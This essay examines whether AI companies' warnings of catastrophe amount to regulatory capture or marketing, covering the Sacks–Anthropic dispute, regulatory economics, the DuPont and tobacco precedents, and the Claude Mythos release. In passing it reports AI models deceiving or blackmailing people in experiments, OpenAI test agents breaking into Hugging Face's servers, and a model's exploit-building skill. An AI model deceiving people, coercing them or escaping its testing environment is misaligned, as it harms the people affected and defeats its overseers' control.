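# Are warnings of AI catastrophe a way to slow competitors? The accusation and how to judge the motives behind safety advocacy

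## The accusation and its different versions

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also warn that it could cause mass death, escape human control or end the human species. Dangers on this scale are called catastrophic risks. Independent researchers and campaign groups give similar warnings. Many of the people who give these warnings engage in safety advocacy, which means arguing publicly for limits, tests or rules on AI because of the harm it could do. Since 2023, a varied group of critics has argued that the warnings are a tactic to burden competitors with regulation, impress customers and investors, distract from harms that AI already causes, or hold back another country.

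The best-known version of this reply came on 14 October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the post for Bloomberg the same day, along with Sacks's further claim that the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

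Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just published a speech. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was "deeply afraid", but he asked for rather little. He wanted companies to listen to the public, and the public to force them to release data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems. He did not propose licences or a halt. Critics can, however, point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

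The exchange was part of a fight over who may regulate AI in the United States. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that it was the only major laboratory to back SB 53, a California transparency law. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* (2025). A week later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols but exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year, and that Anthropic had itself proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that the company would prefer a single federal standard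 and that startups were among its most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer for SB 53, since a startup outside the law's scope pays nothing to comply. It answers less of the wider complaint, which was about a wave of state laws. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could easily want startups that rent Claude to thrive and still want startups that train competing models to fail. The statement also has no bearing on whether Clark was right to be afraid.

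### Overstated, insincere, self-serving

Calling a warning a "strategy" suggests that it is overstated (the danger is smaller than the speaker claims), insincere (the speaker does not believe it), and self-serving (the speaker gains by giving it). Any one of these can be true without the others.

A warning can be overstated, insincere or profitable to the person who gives it without being either of the other two. A retired engineer with no shares and no book to sell may honestly but mistakenly expect disaster within five years. An employee who privately finds talk of extinction silly may sign a statement about it because a friend asked, even though the statement is true and the employee gains nothing by signing. A locksmith who warns a street about burglars may believe the warning, be right, and sell more locks.

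Sacks himself has moved between the versions. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces remarks from May 2025 in which he called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about" but objected that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence. He also suspected an agenda. By August he had gone further. Today Headline's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) describes a post in which he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" because the leading models were clustering at similar levels of performance and none was pulling away. A year later he was less sure about the danger but harsher about the motive. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) covers a post in which he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and then told them to stop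 pretending that their reasons were purely altruistic.

Other observers have separated the claims more deliberately. After years of weighing what companies say about themselves, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported the view of Liron Shapira, a commentator who takes catastrophic risk very seriously, that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried and that the company still profits from how it frames the problem. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, listed ways technology companies gain from talk of extinction, including publicity, influence over regulation, easier recruitment and investment. They noted that some critics want safety researchers to admit these gains "regardless of the validity" of the concern.

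These three claims need different evidence. Judging whether a warning is overstated requires studying AI systems. To judge whether the people giving it are sincere, one has to look at what they said before they had a motive to say it, and what they gave up for it. Evidence that they benefit would come from markets and the text of laws. Sacks's phrase makes it easy to mistake proof that they benefit for proof of all three claims.

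### What counts as regulatory capture

"Regulatory capture" has a more exact meaning than its use on X suggests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. By this definition, it isn't capture if a company lobbies for a rule that is good for the public, or if legislators write a bad rule without industry's help. Some scholars define the term more broadly. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), applies it to any process through which special interests affect what the state does, but that makes nearly all successful lobbying capture, and the term becomes a much weaker accusation.

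Neither condition depends on the speaker's honesty, since an executive who sincerely fears AI can bring about a captured rule, and a cynical one can lobby for a rule that turns out to protect people. A critic who wants to prove capture therefore doesn't need to show what the speaker believes, but does have to show that a particular rule harms the public, which is usually harder than showing that a company would profit from it.

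The bad outcome can also be either rules that are too strict or rules that are too weak. In the classic account, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict requirements, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out. Later scholars added the case in which an industry gets weak rules or none. When Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, most said they feared weak or absent regulation. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this applied, one because AI developers had not yet found a way to make money and the other because training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out. The first reason is weaker now, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year by October 2025.

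A larger survey of news coverage supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) labelled 100 articles for signs of capture and counted 249 instances. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Their list of 27 mechanisms includes playing down harms and hyping technology, but not exaggerating a danger to win strict rules. The count is a poor guide to how common capture is, because a quarter of the articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled on the subject, and the two people labelling each article initially agreed exactly on only 21 of them. The survey is better evidence of what capture usually sounds like in the press. Sacks's case against state laws, that they create a patchwork, slow innovation and help China, sounds similar. His argument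 can still be sound even though it suits the industry, and Anthropic's defenders say the same of the company's arguments.

### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Much of the dispute concerns two kinds of AI model. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and few companies can afford to build one. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. A developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so a rule that requires approval before release affects developers who give models away differently from those who rent out access.

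Investors and opponents of regulation mostly conclude that legislators should discount the warnings and pass fewer rules. Nolan reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make law for the whole country. The think tank R Street casts safety advocates as the "Baptists" in the theory of bootleggers and Baptists, which describes an often unspoken alliance between people who want a rule on principle and people who profit from it. This accusation is milder than it looks, because the Baptists in the theory are sincere.

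People who build or favour open-weight models suspect that they are the target. The regulatory adviser Eric Miller made their case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, so the tests would push out small firms and drive their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's. Miller makes this argument "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations", so it rests on who would gain. Such accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate figures whose talk of regulatory capture seems to serve their own business. They cited statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, by Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and by Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models.

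Critics concerned with present harms share the suspicion but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that corporate alarm works as marketing, because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful, and that it draws attention away from questions about energy, labour and data. They want companies held accountable on those issues under existing and improved law. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes a related view to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, who hold that stories of an imminent machine takeover distract from the concentration of economic and computing power.

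Rival companies and governments have joined in. Elon Musk, who runs the competing laboratory xAI, endorsed Sacks in one word during the October 2025 exchange, while the investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm holds a stake in Anthropic, took the other side. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, reports that by September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia was complaining of excessive alarmism and President Trump was calling talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China. The article also quotes a different accusation from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024. He thinks the danger is entirely real and fears rules that are too weak, and he suspects the companies of talking about the danger to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act.

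The accused also vary, and a motive that fits one may not fit another. Laboratories sell models and could profit from a rule that burdens competitors. Their staff may share in that profit, though some of the most outspoken have resigned. A university professor who signs a warning has no competitor to burden, so critics suggest other motives, such as funding, prestige or ideology. Some, including Bristow and colleagues, argue that well-meaning academics can promote corporate interests without intending to. Campaign groups face questions about their donors. Sacks has extended the charge to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calling it "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, complained of personal attacks on anyone connected to AI safety, and especially on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many safety advocates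 began.

### From the extinction statement to December 2026

- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- June 2023: The investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he cast AI executives who wanted regulation as bootleggers.
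- October 2023: Politico reported that a billionaire-backed network was placing AI advisers in Washington.
- July 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the proposed ban on state AI laws.
- September 2025: California enacted SB 53.
- October 2025: Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and Amodei replied.
- April 2026: Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's skill at hacking.
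- June 2026: Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material.
- June 2026: Days after filing to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) recalled an old charge against it, "doom marketing".
- July 2026: AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and into datasets on Hugging Face.
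- August 2026: Sacks derided a plan for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences.
- September 2026: The Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and called for a pause.
- September 2026: Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slower pace at the frontier, and Sacks told them to go ahead without waiting for permission.
- October 2026: A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing around Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, judged it similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker.
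- December 2026: Freedom Bunker credited Sacks with having seen through Anthropic early, and in the same article carried an alarm of his own, that a company might train a superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions.

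## How safety rules can burden competitors

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Between 1971 and 1986, economists worked out how this happens, and most accusations of regulatory capture in AI rest on their work. Whether the leading AI companies would gain from this depends on what kind of rule they ask for, how much it costs and which competitors it applies to.

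### Why an industry would want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then benefits from it. This is nearly the reverse of what many people assume, which is that governments regulate to protect the public and industries put up with it. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over who may enter its market, measures against substitute products, and help with fixing prices.

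A cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing ones then have to share it, which makes cash less attractive to an industry than it first appears. Stigler gave the example of American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Half that sum in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners preferred quotas because every new refinery would have claimed part of a subsidy. Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

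Stigler also tested the idea on trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, influenced some of the limits. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Comparing the states, Stigler found that they allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long and trucks were therefore less of a threat, and where more roads had good surfaces. Because heavy trucks damage weak roads, the limits seem to have reflected a real harm as well as the railways' interest, although Stigler noted that states where trucks were useful may also have built better roads.

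Two other findings in Stigler's paper fit the usual accusation less well. Small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulators tend to favour them. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Once the state is involved, powerful outsiders also get a say in the industry's affairs.

Later economists kept Stigler's insight but applied it less broadly. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's observation that rules can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many small banks closed under the rules that Congress passed in 2010 to make banking safer. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022)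 cautions that regulation is sometimes, but not always, worse than the problem it addresses.

### When a firm gains from a costly rule

Stigler explained why firms might want rules. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm would profit from a rule that also costs it money. They compared the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its rival goes bankrupt. The large company loses money faster than its victim because it sells more. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable at once, even if the rival stays in business, because a firm with higher costs will usually produce less. They noted that a compulsory product standard might shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm behind it.

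In the model, one large firm sets the price and small firms accept it. A new rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the small firms to produce, so they supply less. Some of their customers turn to the large firm, which can now charge more for the same output. The rule also raises the large firm's costs, but the firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its average cost.

How far the price rises depends on three things: the large firm's market share (s), how strongly the small firms' supply responds to price (f), and how strongly customers' demand does (d). With the large firm's output held fixed, the formula is:

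price rise = rise in small firms' cost per extra unit × (1 − s)f ÷ [(1 − s)f + d]

Suppose the large firm has 60% of the market, f is 2 and d is 1. The fraction is then 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.44. A rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about 44 cents, and the large firm comes out ahead only if its own average cost rises by less than that. If it has 90% of the market, the price rises by only about 17 cents, because the small firms supply too little for their cutbacks to affect the price much. So a company that already dominates its market has little to gain this way from burdening small firms, though it may have more to gain from burdening a strong competitor.

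The gain also shrinks when customers can buy from developers the rule doesn't cover. An American rule that raised costs only for American developers would leave the Chinese company DeepSeek free to compete on price, unless the rule also kept DeepSeek's models out of the American market.

A later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), lists lobbying for regulation among the ways to raise rivals' costs. It also shows that these strategies can harm or benefit everyone else. Total welfare can even rise, for instance when production moves from a high-cost firm to a low-cost one. The paper's calculations focus on buyers and sellers in the affected market, so they leave out the benefit of preventing accidents, which is most of what matters for a rule about catastrophic risk.

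### Bootleggers and Baptists

Firms that want a rule for profit have trouble asking for it openly. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) describes how they get around this. Yandle, an economist, reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He found that many regulators knew quite a lot of economics, though he had expected them to know none. Industry representatives, whom he had expected to be desperate for relief, were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

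His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors close for the day. The two groups never have to meet. According to the Cato Institute, the bootleggers provide economic power, the Baptists provide arguments that a politician can repeat in public, and they win a law that neither could have won alone.

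The Baptists in this story may still be right about drink. Yandle thought such alliances worked best where there was already a serious public concern, and he used alcohol as his example. One way to tell the two groups apart is by the rules they support. A Baptist would also like the police to arrest bootleggers, while a bootlegger wants a law that closes the bars and leaves him alone. An AI company that supports safety rules for self-interested reasons should likewise prefer rules that place little burden on it, and become less supportive when a proposal would restrict its own most advanced work.

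### What a $10 million rule would do

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed. A developer writes one safety protocol and pays for one set of tests whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. These costs don't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the formula above doesn't apply to them. Fixed costs can still hurt competition, as Salop and Scheffman also described, by raising average costs so far that some firms leave the market and others never enter.

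Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, first with no exemption and then with one like SB 53's for firms with less than $500 million in revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 2.5% | 0 |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
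| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption spares the smallest firm the entire cost, which would probably force it to close or deter its founders from starting it. But the rule still burdens competitors closer to the frontier. The firm earning $600 million pays about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the firm earning $10 billion. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million also goes from owing nothing to owing the full $10 million.

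But a cost of 1.7% of revenue is unlikely to ruin a company. If the rule cost $200 million a year, it would take a third of the $600 million firm's revenue and only 2% of the leader's, which could drive the smaller firm out of business. So anyone who says that a rule with an exemption is a plot against rivals needs to estimate the cost of compliance. Revenue is also an odd measure of size in this industry, because a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors before it earns much. A revenue exemption would spare that laboratory, even though it may be the competitor that a leading company fears.

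Researchers disagree about how heavily compliance costs burden startups. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) describes a "compliance trap", in which varying and unstandardised rules could ruin a startup and give the technology giants an advantage. It suggests that specialist firms could handle compliance for many startups at once, spreading the fixed cost among them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the claim that compliance costs are fatal to startups as part of a mistaken belief that countries must give up safety oversight to stay competitive. If specialist firms can spread the cost as the first paper suggests, compliance is less likely to ruin startups, even if they are not exempt from the rules.

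### Different rules burden different firms

Licensing is the closest thing in AI policy to the control over entry that Stigler had in mind, because a developer who can't get a licence can't release a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for approving frontier models, accepts that approval can favour large, older producers even if nobody lobbies for that result. Firms that apply frequently tend to get faster decisions and to need less evidence, and a small firm may not be able to afford the process. Disclosure rules are usually much cheaper to comply with. They favour companies that already publish safety protocols, since those companies have done most of the work, but a competitor can generally catch up by writing the documents.

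The threshold at which a rule applies can matter more than what the rule requires. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses requiring developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This requirement would apply only to the few companies that build frontier models, which tend to be rich enough to afford it.

A safety rule that begins as a burden on the leading AI companies can become a barrier to those behind them, even if the law does not change. This can happen when the rule applies to models above a fixed level of compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Legislators often define frontier models this way. As the technology advances, more companies train models above that level, including some that may be unable to comply. The policy researcher Dean Ball raised this problem in *A Framework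 for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and suggested regulating large companies instead of large models.

Under liability rules, a developer pays when its system causes harm. Newcomers don't have to pay a licence fee to enter the market, and a small firm can't lose more than it owns, so a company with large assets often has the most to lose. Ball's own proposal would change this. Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. If certification were expensive, a large company could buy that protection while a small one stayed exposed. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, partly on cost, which should reduce the problem.

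Rules that affect open-weight models come closest to the "virtually costless" standard in Salop and Scheffman's paper. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and block them. A developer who releases the weights usually can't, and as Ball notes, anyone who has the weights can remove the built-in safeguards, often cheaply. So if a law requires safeguards that nobody can remove, the company with the hosted model carries on roughly as before, while the open-weight developer has to stop releasing weights. An exemption for small firms doesn't help a large company such as Meta that has released open-weight models, and spending more money doesn't solve the problem either. The economics supports this version of the accusation best, but the fact that safeguards can be removed is also the main safety argument for such a law. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits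 of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, and said that this could change.

Rules can also shift costs between a company that builds a general model and the firms that adapt it for hospitals, banks or schools. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) modelled the two kinds of firm as players in a game. They found that badly designed minimum requirements can make AI less safe overall, because the builder leaves safety work to the adapters, who are legally required to do it. Better designed requirements raised safety and benefited both kinds of firm. A large developer could therefore benefit from a safety rule that applies only to its customers, a possibility critics of licensing seldom discuss.

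### Is AI especially open to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), argues that AI safety rules are especially open to capture and that this is a reason to be wary of them. The R Street Institute makes a similar case. Public alarm about AI gives legislators a reason to act quickly, and the systems are so complicated that rule-writers depend on the companies for expertise. The companies also face strong competition, which they might well want the government to reduce. R Street reports that the price of generative AI, adjusted for quality, fell by about 80% after 2023, and that the lead passed back and forth among five or six companies, with around ten more close behind.

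The same conditions can also produce weak rules, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that outcome. A company that knows more than its regulator can play down a danger as easily as exaggerate it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies deploy supposedly protective technology in ways that steer governments towards voluntary standards.

Ball objects more directly that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. His support is thin. In a footnote, he says that large technology firms have instead exploited existing rules, and he cites a study of how Amazon grew within antitrust law. But Ball opposes a central AI regulator and thinks regulatory capture is one of the dangers, so he had no reason to concede the point unless he believed it. His observation makes it less likely that a given AI company is seeking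 a barrier to competitors, but it doesn't rule that out, since companies selling frontier models may behave differently from companies selling advertising or books.

Ball worries more about other industries. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written when California was considering an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, he imagined an office that is created to police catastrophic risks but finds few. Parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions want something done about it. The office needs to justify its budget, and it already regulates the models the parents use. Its staff first ask about bias and the school curriculum, and within a few years they are helping the unions slow the technology down.

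The story is hypothetical, but it matches Stigler's finding that regulation lets powerful outsiders into an industry's affairs. An AI company that asks for a strong regulator can't be sure who will control it in ten years. If lawyers, doctors or teachers end up with more influence over the regulator than the company has, the company will have helped create its own opponent. A calculating executive would probably ask for a narrow measure, such as a disclosure law or a fixed set of tests, rather than a new agency with wide powers.

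### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the American chemical company, was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont disputed the science and fought regulation for more than a decade, though it promised to stop production if good evidence showed that CFCs endangered health.

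British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. A year later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the chemicals by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, still refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase them out.

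James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that profit was a major motive in DuPont's strategy. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make. The replacements were harder to develop and would sell at higher prices, and DuPont had the research capacity to be among the first to supply them. An international treaty also suited DuPont better than an American law because it would put pressure on foreign competitors. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many European producers had faced much weaker limits. This is very close to the situation Salop and Scheffman described, in which a rule costs the leading firm something but costs its rivals more.

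The danger was still real, and independent scientists had established it before DuPont accepted it. Later assessments for the United Nations found that the treaty had worked, and one from 2022 projected that ozone over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The rule served the public even though some replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments later agreed to cut.

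DuPont had the same commercial interest throughout March 1988, but the evidence changed. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Profit may explain why DuPont was willing to support a treaty in 1986, but it doesn't explain as well why the company decided to give up CFCs within two weeks of that report.

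### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

American tobacco companies had benefited from health rules long before 2009. In *Regulation* magazine (2007), the legal researcher Joseph Rotondi describes the effects of Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio. The ban also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to carry. The main networks had shown 1,300 of these in 1968 alone. The ban saved the industry about $200 million a year and denied new brands an effective way to become known, and cigarette sales rose after it took effect.

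In 2007 Congress was considering a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Altria, the owner of Philip Morris, supported it, as did the American Heart Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Altria sold 51% of American cigarettes at the time, and Rotondi predicted that regulation would help it keep or increase that share. Its main competitors, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's biggest brand. Congress passed a version of it in 2009. The law helped companies with well-known brands because it restricted advertising further, required companies to get the FDA's permission before claiming that a product was less harmful, and made it hard to introduce new cigarettes.

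The danger of smoking was beyond reasonable doubt, although Philip Morris had a record of dishonesty about it. Its chief executive told Congress in 1994 that he did not believe nicotine was addictive, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the company and others had deceived the public for decades. Anyone who judged the health claim by the character of the company that now accepted it would have wrongly concluded that the claim was false.

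The law's benefit to the public is harder to judge than in the ozone case. Adult smoking in the United States fell from about one in five in 2009 to about one in nine by 2023, but it had been falling for decades, and higher taxes and electronic cigarettes probably contributed. The law banned most flavoured cigarettes but not menthol, and a menthol ban the FDA proposed in 2022 never took effect. Altria's share of cigarette sales fell somewhat below half between 2009 and 2023, so it did not gain the predicted monopoly, though its share might have fallen further without the law.

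*Baptists, Bootleggers & Electronic Cigarettes* describes how the alliance of cigarette makers and anti-smoking groups has since supported tighter rules on electronic cigarettes, which compete with cigarettes. The public interest in these rules is much less clear, because many smokers use electronic cigarettes to give up a more dangerous product. An alliance that has supported a rule that benefits the public can therefore go on to support one that may not.

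The ozone and tobacco cases show that a firm may profit from a rule against a real danger, but not how often that happens. People remember these cases because the dangers proved real. The butter producers in Stigler's example, who wanted the state to suppress margarine, could point to no comparable danger. AI also differs from both cases in the evidence available. Independent scientists had measured the loss of ozone, and doctors had counted the deaths from smoking, before DuPont and Philip Morris changed their positions, so nobody had to rely on either company's claims. The worst outcomes that AI companies describe have not happened, and some of the best evidence about how close they are is held by the companies that would have to comply with the rules.

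## Warnings as advertising and as a diversion from present harms

A warning about AI can be worth money to the company that gives it even if no law follows. Critics such as Luccioni and LaCroix suspect that such warnings serve as both marketing and a diversion. The two uses have different audiences, since marketing has to persuade people with money to spend, while a diversion has to distract the public and legislators from surveillance, job losses, military contracts and copyright.

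### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam in bulk, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI described this as a staged release, but many critics remember it as a company publishing a model it had called too dangerous to publish.

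John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times in July 2026 that OpenAI had been running the same messaging campaign ever since. He said the campaign openly presents the technology as dangerous while implying that it is powerful and deserves large investments and "privileged regulatory status". The dates only partly support this account. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019 and did not charge for access to its models until the following year. But it set up a profit-making arm a month after the announcement and took $1 billion from Microsoft that July, so it did have a reason to impress investors.

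Thickstun was commenting on a newer incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's servers. He called OpenAI's account of it primarily a public-relations story. OpenAI may well have described the break-in in flattering terms, but it did not invent it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who has no obvious reason to advertise OpenAI, publicly thanked the Chinese company Z.ai for a model that had helped in the defence.

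In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as accusations. Cory Doctorow's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Pluralistic, 2023) illustrates it with Facebook. Critics said the company had learned to control its users by manipulating dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Doctorow thinks the claim rested on weak psychology but suited Facebook, which could charge advertisers more if even its enemies believed it could make people buy things. The claim also drew attention away from what he considers the real sources of Facebook's power, such as predatory pricing and buying up competitors. The critics were sincere and earned nothing from Facebook.

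The accusation returned in force on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to everyone because of its "large increase in capabilities". It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Naureckas (2026), of the media watchdog FAIR, quoted the critic Brian Phillips's view that "too dangerous to release" was a move the industry had made before. An article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compared the announcement with "fear, uncertainty and doubt", a sales tactic named in the 1970s. The comparison is loose, because the phrase originally described IBM salesmen who raised doubts about other companies' computers, while Anthropic was raising doubts about its own product.

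In a podcast interview reported by Digital Today, Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's warnings "fear-based marketing" and compared the company to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on your head, and offers to sell you a bomb shelter. OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and rule by a small elite, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic among business customers at the time, and Altman had been giving similar warnings himself since 2015.

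Critics often ask why no other industry advertises this way. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagined Ford publishing a report about its trucks catching fire and adding that it could do nothing while less cautious carmakers existed. He calls the AI version "doom trolling". The comparison mocks hypocrisy well, but it doesn't explain how the marketing would work. Catching fire makes a truck worse, but a program that can break into computers is more useful to anyone who has to find the weak points in a network, so in this field danger and usefulness are nearly the same thing. That isn't true of every danger. Anthropic has also published experiments in which its models deceived or blackmailed people, and few banks would want to buy a model that does that, though a critic could reply that a machine clever enough to lie sounds clever enough to be useful.

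*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests why such claims might appeal to investors. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" concerns a transformation of civilisation at some unspecified date, so nobody can check it and it can keep attracting money for much longer. The concept fits some talk of superintelligence fairly well, but it fits the claims about Mythos badly, because outsiders could test the model's hacking skills within weeks.

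### Was the Mythos warning exaggerated?

Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software weaknesses and building exploits, which use a weakness to crash a program or take control of it. The research group Epoch AI examined the two skills separately in its review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026).

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that some sceptics who had judged the two models equal had often relied on results from an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy for both models that neither could show a lead.

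The evidence on Mythos's ability to find weaknesses was harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million worth of free use, so organisations were searching much harder than before, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of Curl, a program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over its code. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos's advantage lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

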